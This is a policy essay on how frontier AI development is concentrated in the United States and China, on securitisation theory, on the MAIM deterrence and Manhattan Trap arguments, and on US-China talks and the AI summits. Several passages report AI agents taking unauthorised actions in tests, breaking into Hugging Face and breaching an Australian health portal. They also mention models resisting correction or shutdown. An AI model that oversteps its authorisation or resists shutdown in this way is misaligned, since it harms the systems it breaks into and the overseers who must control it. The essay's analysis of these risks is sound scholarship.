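# Global justice and the representation of non-great-power states in AI safety governance

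## Who builds frontier AI, and who lives with the results

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models are trained on very large amounts of data and can do many jobs, from writing software to answering medical questions. The frontier moves as newer models overtake older ones, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Few companies can afford training on that scale, and nearly all of them are based in the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. Other states, from rich US allies to small islands, mostly use models built by American or Chinese companies.

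Safety policy for these models deals with misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network or to get help making a pathogen. In an accident, a model that people rely on fails without anyone intending harm. Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it or shut it down. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers that narrower AI systems do not carry: real help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

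The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of the rise may come from closer reporting. Loss of control has so far appeared only on a small scale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Researchers disagree about whether episodes like these point towards a failure that nobody could reverse.

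What a model can do depends largely on choices its developer makes before release, so where it is developed matters to people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such imagery, but users may generate it wherever the model is available. Police in Nairobi or Lisbon then have to deal with the results of a decision made in California or Hangzhou.

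### How concentrated development is

*Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), reported that the two leading powers had around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. It also reported that they produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. The 90% figure matches a count by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, data centres and models. Newer estimates are available in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

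| Measure | United States | China | Other states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Destination of AI computing power since 2022, estimate of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada and France 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | not covered | India 50,460; Germany 48,520; Britain 34,370 | Stanford HAI |

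The drop from about 90% to 82% between the first two rows is not evidence that computing power is spreading to other countries, because Epoch AI built the older figure from a list of known clusters and the newer one from customs records and chip production. In the newer data, the American share has been growing. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly numbers, the United States accounted for 60% to 63% of new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

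China's share is the least certain number in the table. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100) were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million by two separate methods, but with confidence only to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty concerns the gap between the two leading powers and gives no reason to think that a third country is close to either of them.

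Location also overstates what the other states control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's cluster data, notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Ownership is a better guide, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. So a good part of the 18% attributed to other states is probably in data centres owned by American firms.

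Model counts vary even for a single year. For 2024, a Fudan University summary of the AI Index gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models, a total of 55, while ECFR gives 73. Epoch AI, which supplies the Index's data, keeps adding older models to its list, so its counts for past years rise. Stanford's latest edition describes releases as having fallen in 2025 in every major area, which would put the revised 2024 counts above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Comparing editions is therefore a poor way to identify a trend, but the 2025 numbers in the table all come from a single snapshot of February 2026.

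"Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier". Epoch AI's staff pick models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and a small academic model can qualify. Poleg added up the estimated training computation of the models in the same database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. A few firms dominate within the two countries. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and universities on their own produced one.

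AI researchers are much more widely spread than chips. India and Germany each have about 50,000 AI authors and inventors. Switzerland and Singapore have around 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. These figures leave out China because Zeki, the company that compiled them, identifies talent only outside it. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though India still had the largest net loss of AI talent in the sample in 2025. On these numbers, a shortage of chips and capital is the main obstacle to building frontier models in most rich states, and a lack of expertise is a smaller one.

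### Four groups of other states

"The rest of the world" covers governments that differ greatly in what they can do about frontier AI and its effects. They can usefully be divided into four groups, though some countries belong to more than one.

The chip-supply states are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each is home to firms that control a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that has few suppliers and is hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it does not ship them to China (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). Japanese firms supply chipmaking equipment and materials. South Korean firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the insurer Allianz Trade estimates that the country's AI-related exports more than doubled year on year in early 2026 (cited in Insurance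 Business, *US AI imports surge, report finds*). Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, holds the tightest chokepoint because one company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The group's leverage grows when chips are scarce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power, and it expects new factories to take years (CNAS, 2026).

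Rich allies without a frontier developer include Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia. They have large markets and skilled regulators, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models directly. France and Canada are hard to classify because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both companies fall below California's threshold for training computation. Germany, Japan and Britain led in traditional supercomputing but now play a marginal part in AI computing. The Gulf monarchies are similarly wealthy and dependent. For example, Epoch AI's data include a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 will build and run with American firms.

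India and Brazil are examples of large emerging economies. Their influence comes from the size of their markets and their standing among developing countries. India has the second-largest pool of AI authors and inventors outside China, and Brazil is writing AI legislation ahead of several members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. Neither country appears in Stanford's chart of notable AI models for 2025.

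Small or poor states, such as Barbados and Malawi, have the least to bargain with. Barbados has a high average income but fewer than 300,000 people, while Malawi has more than twenty million people and one of the lowest average incomes in the world. University of Oxford research, reported in the Croatian trade magazine Mreža (*Globalna AI računalna središta*), found data centres able to train or run AI in only 33 countries, 24 of them with enough capacity to matter for training. That leaves some 160 states with none. Many people in poor countries also lack internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures that put 27% of people in low-income countries online, against 67% worldwide.

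### "Middle power" and "Global South"

Writers on AI governance more often use two other terms for these countries. A middle power is a state that cannot match the leading AI powers but has enough wealth, market size, technology or diplomatic standing to affect outcomes. The Global South consists of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and for many writers the term also refers to a shared history. India and Brazil fit both terms, while the Netherlands and Canada are only middle powers and Malawi is only part of the Global South.

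Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji use for countries in roughly the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. China fits awkwardly under either label, and Okolo and Raji count it as an exception because it has the computing resources, data and expertise that most of the Global Majority lacks.

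"Middle power" has no agreed meaning in international relations or in writing on AI. The policy analyst Anton Leicht reserves the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws contain some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They define an AI middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a model's capabilities are set, but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how companies deploy the model. ECFR uses a list of like-minded economies: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. It treats the Global South as a separate group, which these economies could together supply with an alternative to American and Chinese products, although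 it also describes India as part of the Global South.

The definition of "middle power" affects which countries a coalition of middle powers would include. Leicht's definition covers wealthy economies and leaves out Kenya, which Schwab and colleagues' definition includes. Neither definition has an obvious place for Barbados or Malawi, so an arrangement that satisfies every middle power could still exclude most of the world's governments.

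A few companies decide what frontier models can do, and only two governments can regulate those companies at home, but people everywhere bear the risk. In the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that countries outside the American-Chinese contest have hardly any influence over how companies build and test AI or over the rules for it. That is truer of Malawi than of the Netherlands, which can withhold a machine that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere. The question is what the people who bear the risk can fairly demand of those companies and governments, and whether the answer changes once governments call AI a national security matter. In security, states customarily act in secret, consult their closest allies first and put their own citizens ahead of everyone else's. They also spend money and impose controls most quickly in this field, and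 a dangerous technology may well require both.

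## What it means to treat AI safety as national security

In international relations, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School of security studies. They were less interested in how serious a threat is than in how it acquires this special status. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Governments accept traffic deaths as a given but have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

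In this account an issue can lie outside politics, within ordinary politics or beyond it. Ordinary politics has public rules and procedures, and opponents can contest what a government does. Securitisation takes an issue past those procedures. It starts when a securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or the climate. An audience then has to accept the claim, and this may be the public or only a small circle of political and military leaders. If the audience accepts it, the government can take emergency measures that people would otherwise resist. If not, the declaration remains what the theory calls a securitising move.

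By this standard, the securitisation of AI is incomplete. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips on security grounds, which departs from its normal trade policy, but California passed Senate Bill 53 through its ordinary legislative process. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) described both leading AI powers as undecided. People who expect a military contest want to tightly restrict access to frontier models, while those who expect an economic contest want to sell AI widely.

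It is also hard to say whose acceptance would count. Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions and vagueness in the Copenhagen School's central concepts. With AI, the audience could be Congress, the security agencies or American voters. Foreign governments are seldom part of that audience, so a state can securitise AI without persuading anyone abroad.

Securitisation can bring money and quick decisions, which is why some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to treat climate change as a security threat. Opponents associate it with more executive power, suspended rights, secrecy and state violence, as Martin (2022) notes in *Climate Change and Global Security*. Of these, secrecy matters most to other states, because a government that cannot see an AI model's test results cannot judge the danger to its own population. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking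 of any supposedly global threat whose security is at stake, what threatens it and who provides it.

### When the referent object is humanity

Some writers use "macrosecuritisation" for securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity or civilisation. The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote the fullest account of how this idea applies to threats of human extinction. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object and human survival as its core value. States and global institutions would carry it out through mutual restraint and resilience as well as their own capabilities, and would take future generations into account. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute in the journal *Global Policy*, lists artificial general intelligence, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change among the man-made dangers that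 concerned him.

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears went on to link the failure of such attempts to competition among the strongest states. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), none of the many attempts to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded.

A security policy can name humanity as its referent object, the thing to be protected, while a handful of governments make the decisions. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) wants a move towards "common security", but mainly through better relations among the great powers.

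### Three framings of one pathogen

Three ways of describing AI risk recur in policy debates. In the national-security framing, AI risk is mainly a threat to one's own state that the state's security institutions should address. In the great-power-competition framing, AI is mainly a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. In the common-security framing, AI risk is a threat to all of humanity that no state can address alone.

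Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a frontier model could guide a small group with little training through making and spreading a lethal virus. They introduce this danger with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI assistance might do far worse because a biological agent copies itself. They also report that some models without safeguards outperform experts on virology benchmarks, although answering questions is easier than laboratory work.

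| Framing | The danger in this case | Policy it suggests | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | An attack on the state's own population | Classified tests, identity checks on users, protection of models against theft | Developers, the home state's security agencies, close allies |
| Great-power competition | The rival acquires the capability, or safety rules slow the home industry | Keep chips and models from the rival; avoid rules that cost time | The United States, China and the states that each can recruit |
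| Common security | An outbreak that spreads wherever it begins | Shared limits on releasing such models, disease surveillance, wide access to vaccines | All states, including those with no AI industry |

The policies in the first row could stop many attacks, but they depend on control over the model. Identity checks by an American company don't stop anyone from downloading a comparable model from a foreign website. An outbreak could also begin in a country that played no part in the checks and has few laboratories to detect the virus.

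Framing AI as a competition can justify opposite policies. A government that fears a Chinese weapon has reason to test its own companies' models and guard them closely. However, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that opposes even mandatory tests for weapons capabilities because, in its view, they would let China win. Competition also contributes to the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and lead its rival to take precautions too. If the leading powers kept their models to themselves, AI Frontiers expects that middle powers would have to choose a patron and show that they were useful and could keep secrets. It expects low-income countries to have especially little leverage.

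Common security includes the most participants because the virus could enter the human population anywhere. It is also the hardest to organise, since one state that allows the release of a dangerous model can undo the others' restraint. These framings are tendencies and often appear together. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about national security, but they also propose an international ban on publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist. Their proposal draws on the Biological Weapons Convention.

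A change of framing need not change an institution's daily work very much. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of foreign and defence ministers. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, its concerns ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity's loss of control over AI. Under the new name it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

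Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and much of it did not. The institute stayed in the science and technology department, went on testing frontier models and kept its research on loss of control, which includes the unauthorised actions by AI agents that it counted in July 2026. The clearer change was in whom the institute was meant to protect. At its 2023 launch that was humanity, but Kyle spoke of protecting the citizens of Britain and its allies.

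### How mutual sabotage might restrain rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the security framing to all of AI policy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time of writing. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they see threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control.

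Their strategy has three parts. Deterrence discourages rival states from racing for dominance. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. It includes controlling chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness includes domestic chip factories, secure drone supplies, laws for AI agents and measures to keep politics stable as machines take over jobs.

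Deterrence takes the form of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The argument has five steps:

1. A state that pursues a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance through superintelligence, endangers its rivals whether or not the project works. If it keeps control of the AI, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
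2. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it is complete.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the developer, secretly corrupt its training data or weights, attack its power and cooling systems, and in the extreme case bomb its data centres.
4. The state cannot protect the project well enough to rule out such attacks.
5. Once all sides understand this, none can expect a bid for monopoly to succeed, so each holds back.

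Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading powers are already close to this condition and need no treaty to reach it. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear which acts they regard as more serious than others, build large data centres far from cities, open those centres to some inspection, and prevent rogue regimes from acquiring large numbers of chips.

One objection to Step 4 is that a rich state could put its data centres underground. The reply is that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and insiders could still damage the project, and rivals could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

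Steps 2 and 5 depend on recognising a dangerous project in time. A missile launch is easy to identify, whereas a large data centre might be training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The paper proposes inspections, perhaps later by AI systems that examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, though it calls this use of AI speculative. It also classes defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clean solution. Without an agreed threshold, a government could cross a rival's line without knowing it existed.

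Covert sabotage is also hard to reconcile with deterrence, which requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack. The paper recommends some cyberattacks because they leave few traces and training runs are unpredictable anyway. A government whose training run fails might blame a software fault and try again, or blame the wrong country. The paper also calls for rivals to agree on the order of escalation so that neither mistakes a small attack for the start of a war. This would help somewhat when the victim knows who attacked, but much less otherwise.

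Hendrycks and colleagues answer the charge that they advocate attacks on other countries' facilities by saying that they are analysing a dynamic between major powers, as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear deterrence. But they also advise states to expand their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, and that ability could make a rival less secure even if nobody used it.

The nuclear precedent is disputed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb, calls long-run reliance on nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe" and examines how states became locked into it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want their standoff to last for decades either. They hope it will give way to slow development of superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits, but they do not specify which states would supervise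 or negotiate.

### Where other states appear in the strategy

The paper describes the parties to MAIM as superpowers. Its logic doesn't limit the role to two countries, since a project is at risk if any rival finds it unacceptable. In practice, though, few states could discover a secret training run and disable it, and fewer still could withstand the retaliation. A middle power with skilled hackers might qualify, but a country such as Malawi would not.

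Nonproliferation leaves more room for states that are not great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and a ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills would need many signatories. But their examples of cooperation are American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. They would also let several "responsible states" keep weaponisable models, but do not say who would decide which states are responsible.

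The paper treats Taiwan as a supplier. It regards Taiwan's near-monopoly on the most advanced chips as a weakness for the West, because a Chinese invasion would cut off the supply, and recommends that countries build factories at home. This is sensible advice for countries that buy chips, but if they followed it, Taiwan would gradually lose the near-monopoly that gives other governments a strong reason to care about its safety. The paper also treats foreign scientists as a resource, and advises the United States to make it easier for them to immigrate.

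The paper's example of a smuggling route is Singapore, where a facility might buy chips legally and then send them on to China. Its remedy includes more enforcement officers making visits in person. Third countries could also be attacked. If a Gulf data centre run with American firms housed a project that China feared, any attack would hit the host state's territory. Building far from cities, as the paper recommends, would reduce the deaths but would not give the host state a say over the risk.

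The paper gives most other states no active role. India, the world's most populous country, is mentioned only as the site of the 1984 Bhopal chemical leak. Yet the paper argues that one loss of control could endanger everyone, which includes people whose governments have no part in the response.

### The security argument against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from similar assumptions but recommends a different policy. It responds to calls for an American crash AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, including one from a congressional advisory commission in November 2024. The case for racing assumes that the first state to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating.

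The first danger is war. If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps believing it could keep the conflict limited. Even if the project survived, the racing state might lose control of a system that by assumption could defeat any army. An advance sudden enough to produce such an advantage would also leave little time to develop safeguards. Finally, if the operators did control the system, they would have overwhelming power at home, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

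Whether restraint is possible depends on what kind of game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

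The figures show how much trust is necessary. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to 50%. The numbers are invented, but they support the paper's claim that verification need not be perfect when a race is very dangerous. The paper predicts that satellites, whistleblowers and outside auditors would provide enough verification, because a project of this kind would need enormous data centres.

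Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a bid for monopoly, but they doubt that states would keep a bargain without the threat of force, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Whether that threat is needed depends on how much a government would value being the only one with superintelligence. If it preferred this to mutual restraint, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of sabotage might be the only thing stopping it from cheating. If it believed Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war, loss of control and tyranny, it would see little to gain from cheating. But governments may not believe those warnings, and *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states are well informed without showing that real ones are.

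The game has two players, the United States and China. Russia appears as another nuclear-armed adversary, and US allies appear as possible partners in an American project. Even the third danger concerns the winning state's constitution, although foreigners under the same dominance would never have had a vote in that state. Other states would benefit greatly from a bargain that prevented a race, but the argument does not require their consent or participation.

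Katzke and Futerman make this choice openly. They quote Sears's point that no state can survive the end of humanity, so a threat to humankind is also a threat to every nation. They agree, but reply that a state may still gamble. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States counts the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that human survival matters more from humanity's point of view, but say that their case for cooperation does not depend on it.

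The calculation is different for a third country. If a Chinese project carried the same 10% risk of losing control, American restraint would leave a 2% chance of catastrophe (20% of 10%), compared with 10% if the United States built the system. A close ally that feared Chinese dominance as much as Washington does might still want the United States to go ahead, but a state that expected to be subordinate to whichever power won would prefer it to stop.

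## Does the security framing push other states off the agenda?

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States decides whether to build superintelligence without asking what a third country would prefer. Critics of the security framing suspect that real governments do the same and that the framing encourages it. A testable version of this claim is that the more governments treat AI safety as a rivalry between states, the less attention they pay to cross-border harm, fairness between states, and the participation of states outside the rivalry.

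Attention here means things an observer can check, such as what officials put into agreements and speeches, whom they invite, and whom they promise to warn. The claim that security framing pushes other states off the agenda applies to the national-security and great-power-competition framings. The common-security framing should increase attention to those states.

At least four mechanisms could be at work.

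| Mechanism | How it would narrow the agenda | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting one's own state | Harm abroad is not a reason to act | Official texts that list dangers to the home population and no others |
| Treating only rivals as relevant | A government talks to those who could threaten it | Warnings and agreements between the leading powers, with none for countries that merely use their models |
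| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot learn enough to take part | Unpublished agreements, test results and incident reports |
| Zero-sum reasoning | Any gain for others looks like a loss | Officials who refuse to share knowledge, or reject common rules because a rival might benefit |

When a security agreement leaves out third parties, the security framing may not be the reason, because governments also leave third parties out of agreements that have nothing to do with security. Comparisons are more informative when a government changes how it frames AI while its AI capability stays much the same, or when two governments with similar capability frame AI differently.

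### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the American side of the dialogue. In June 2026 he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he spent about eight hours in New York with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, partly discussing how the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

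Washington and Beijing discussed dangers that cross borders. Bessent named out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). So rivalry did not keep cross-border risk off the agenda, although it may have limited whose exposure to it the two governments considered.

President Trump and President Xi settled the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for the vastly superhuman systems that Hendrycks and colleagues write about. The Chinese State Council's version kept the term "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China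 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's The Tribune, takes the new term as a sign that both governments now see frontier AI as closer to nuclear command than to trade in software. But according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump explained the term to reporters more simply, saying that "artificial" means fake. The change of name is therefore poor evidence of securitisation.

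Whom the channel would warn, and about what, matters more. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, at the time of the announcement, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel unfavourably with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it says worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

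In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, the technology consultant Paul Triolo proposes notification when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests another possible trigger, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

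The same article mentions a case that such a channel would miss. The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. Because the developer was American and the victim was Australian, a channel between the US and China would not have warned Australia even if it had worked perfectly. Australia is a close US ally and can expect to hear by other routes, but a government without such ties would depend on the company or the press.

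Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Either could use the direct channel to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. No role for any third state appears in the accounts of the speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) or The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

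News summaries leave things out, and even a real omission would prove little. In the same speech, Bessent spoke of China's promise to import at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans. Brazil, China's largest soybean supplier, was not part of that deal despite its obvious interest in it, and securitisation isn't needed to explain why. Brazil might also gain from the AI dialogue without joining it. If better testing made American and Chinese models safer, people would benefit wherever companies sell those models, though their governments would have to take the test results on trust.

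Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Taken literally, this would cover an attack on a third country as well as one on the other power, so it may be the most valuable result of the talks for other states.

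However, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed by Rediff (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

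A much larger group of states has debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on particularly inhumane arms. Their efforts to negotiate a binding agreement recently suffered a setback, according to the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches. The understanding between Trump and Xi could help those talks if the two powers brought it to Geneva. If they kept it to themselves, other states would have no text to cite and no way to hold either power to it.

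The officials' remarks about winning are the clearest evidence of zero-sum reasoning. After the September summit, Trump said he did not want to open up American AI development to China because the United States was ahead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he announced "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins", and suggested that no third country was close. He also told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though his stated worry, that rules would destroy the technology's potential, is at least as much commercial as military.

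Rivalry also shaped Bessent's account of the danger: he said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he meant AI-driven break-ins of every kind, the events of 2026 contradict him. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the agent that breached the Australian portal was also OpenAI's. A government that expects attacks only from its rival's models has little reason to warn other countries about models from its own laboratories.

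By early December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents companies must report.

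Unfinished work of this sort explains the arrangement's vagueness at least as well as secrecy does. Secrecy could matter more once the channel is running, because Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. That protection would also keep the information from third countries.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, called it the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on the misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as inherently international. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. So a meeting about extreme risks, framed largely as common security, included several countries of the Global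 South, but more than 160 other governments took no part.

The word "safety" soon disappeared from the title of the AI summits. A Bloomberg Opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint traces the change from the "AI Summit" in Seoul in 2024 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, while ministers from more countries signed a separate statement. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

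The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. One of the British government's objections was that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit ended, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

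Britain's change fits the claim rather well. Between 2023 and 2025, Britain did not become a frontier power or grow much weaker, but it went from hosting a broad declaration to rejecting one, partly on security grounds. However, it had also elected a new government, which had reason to avoid a public split with Washington over AI. A single refusal is not enough to tell how much each of these influences mattered.

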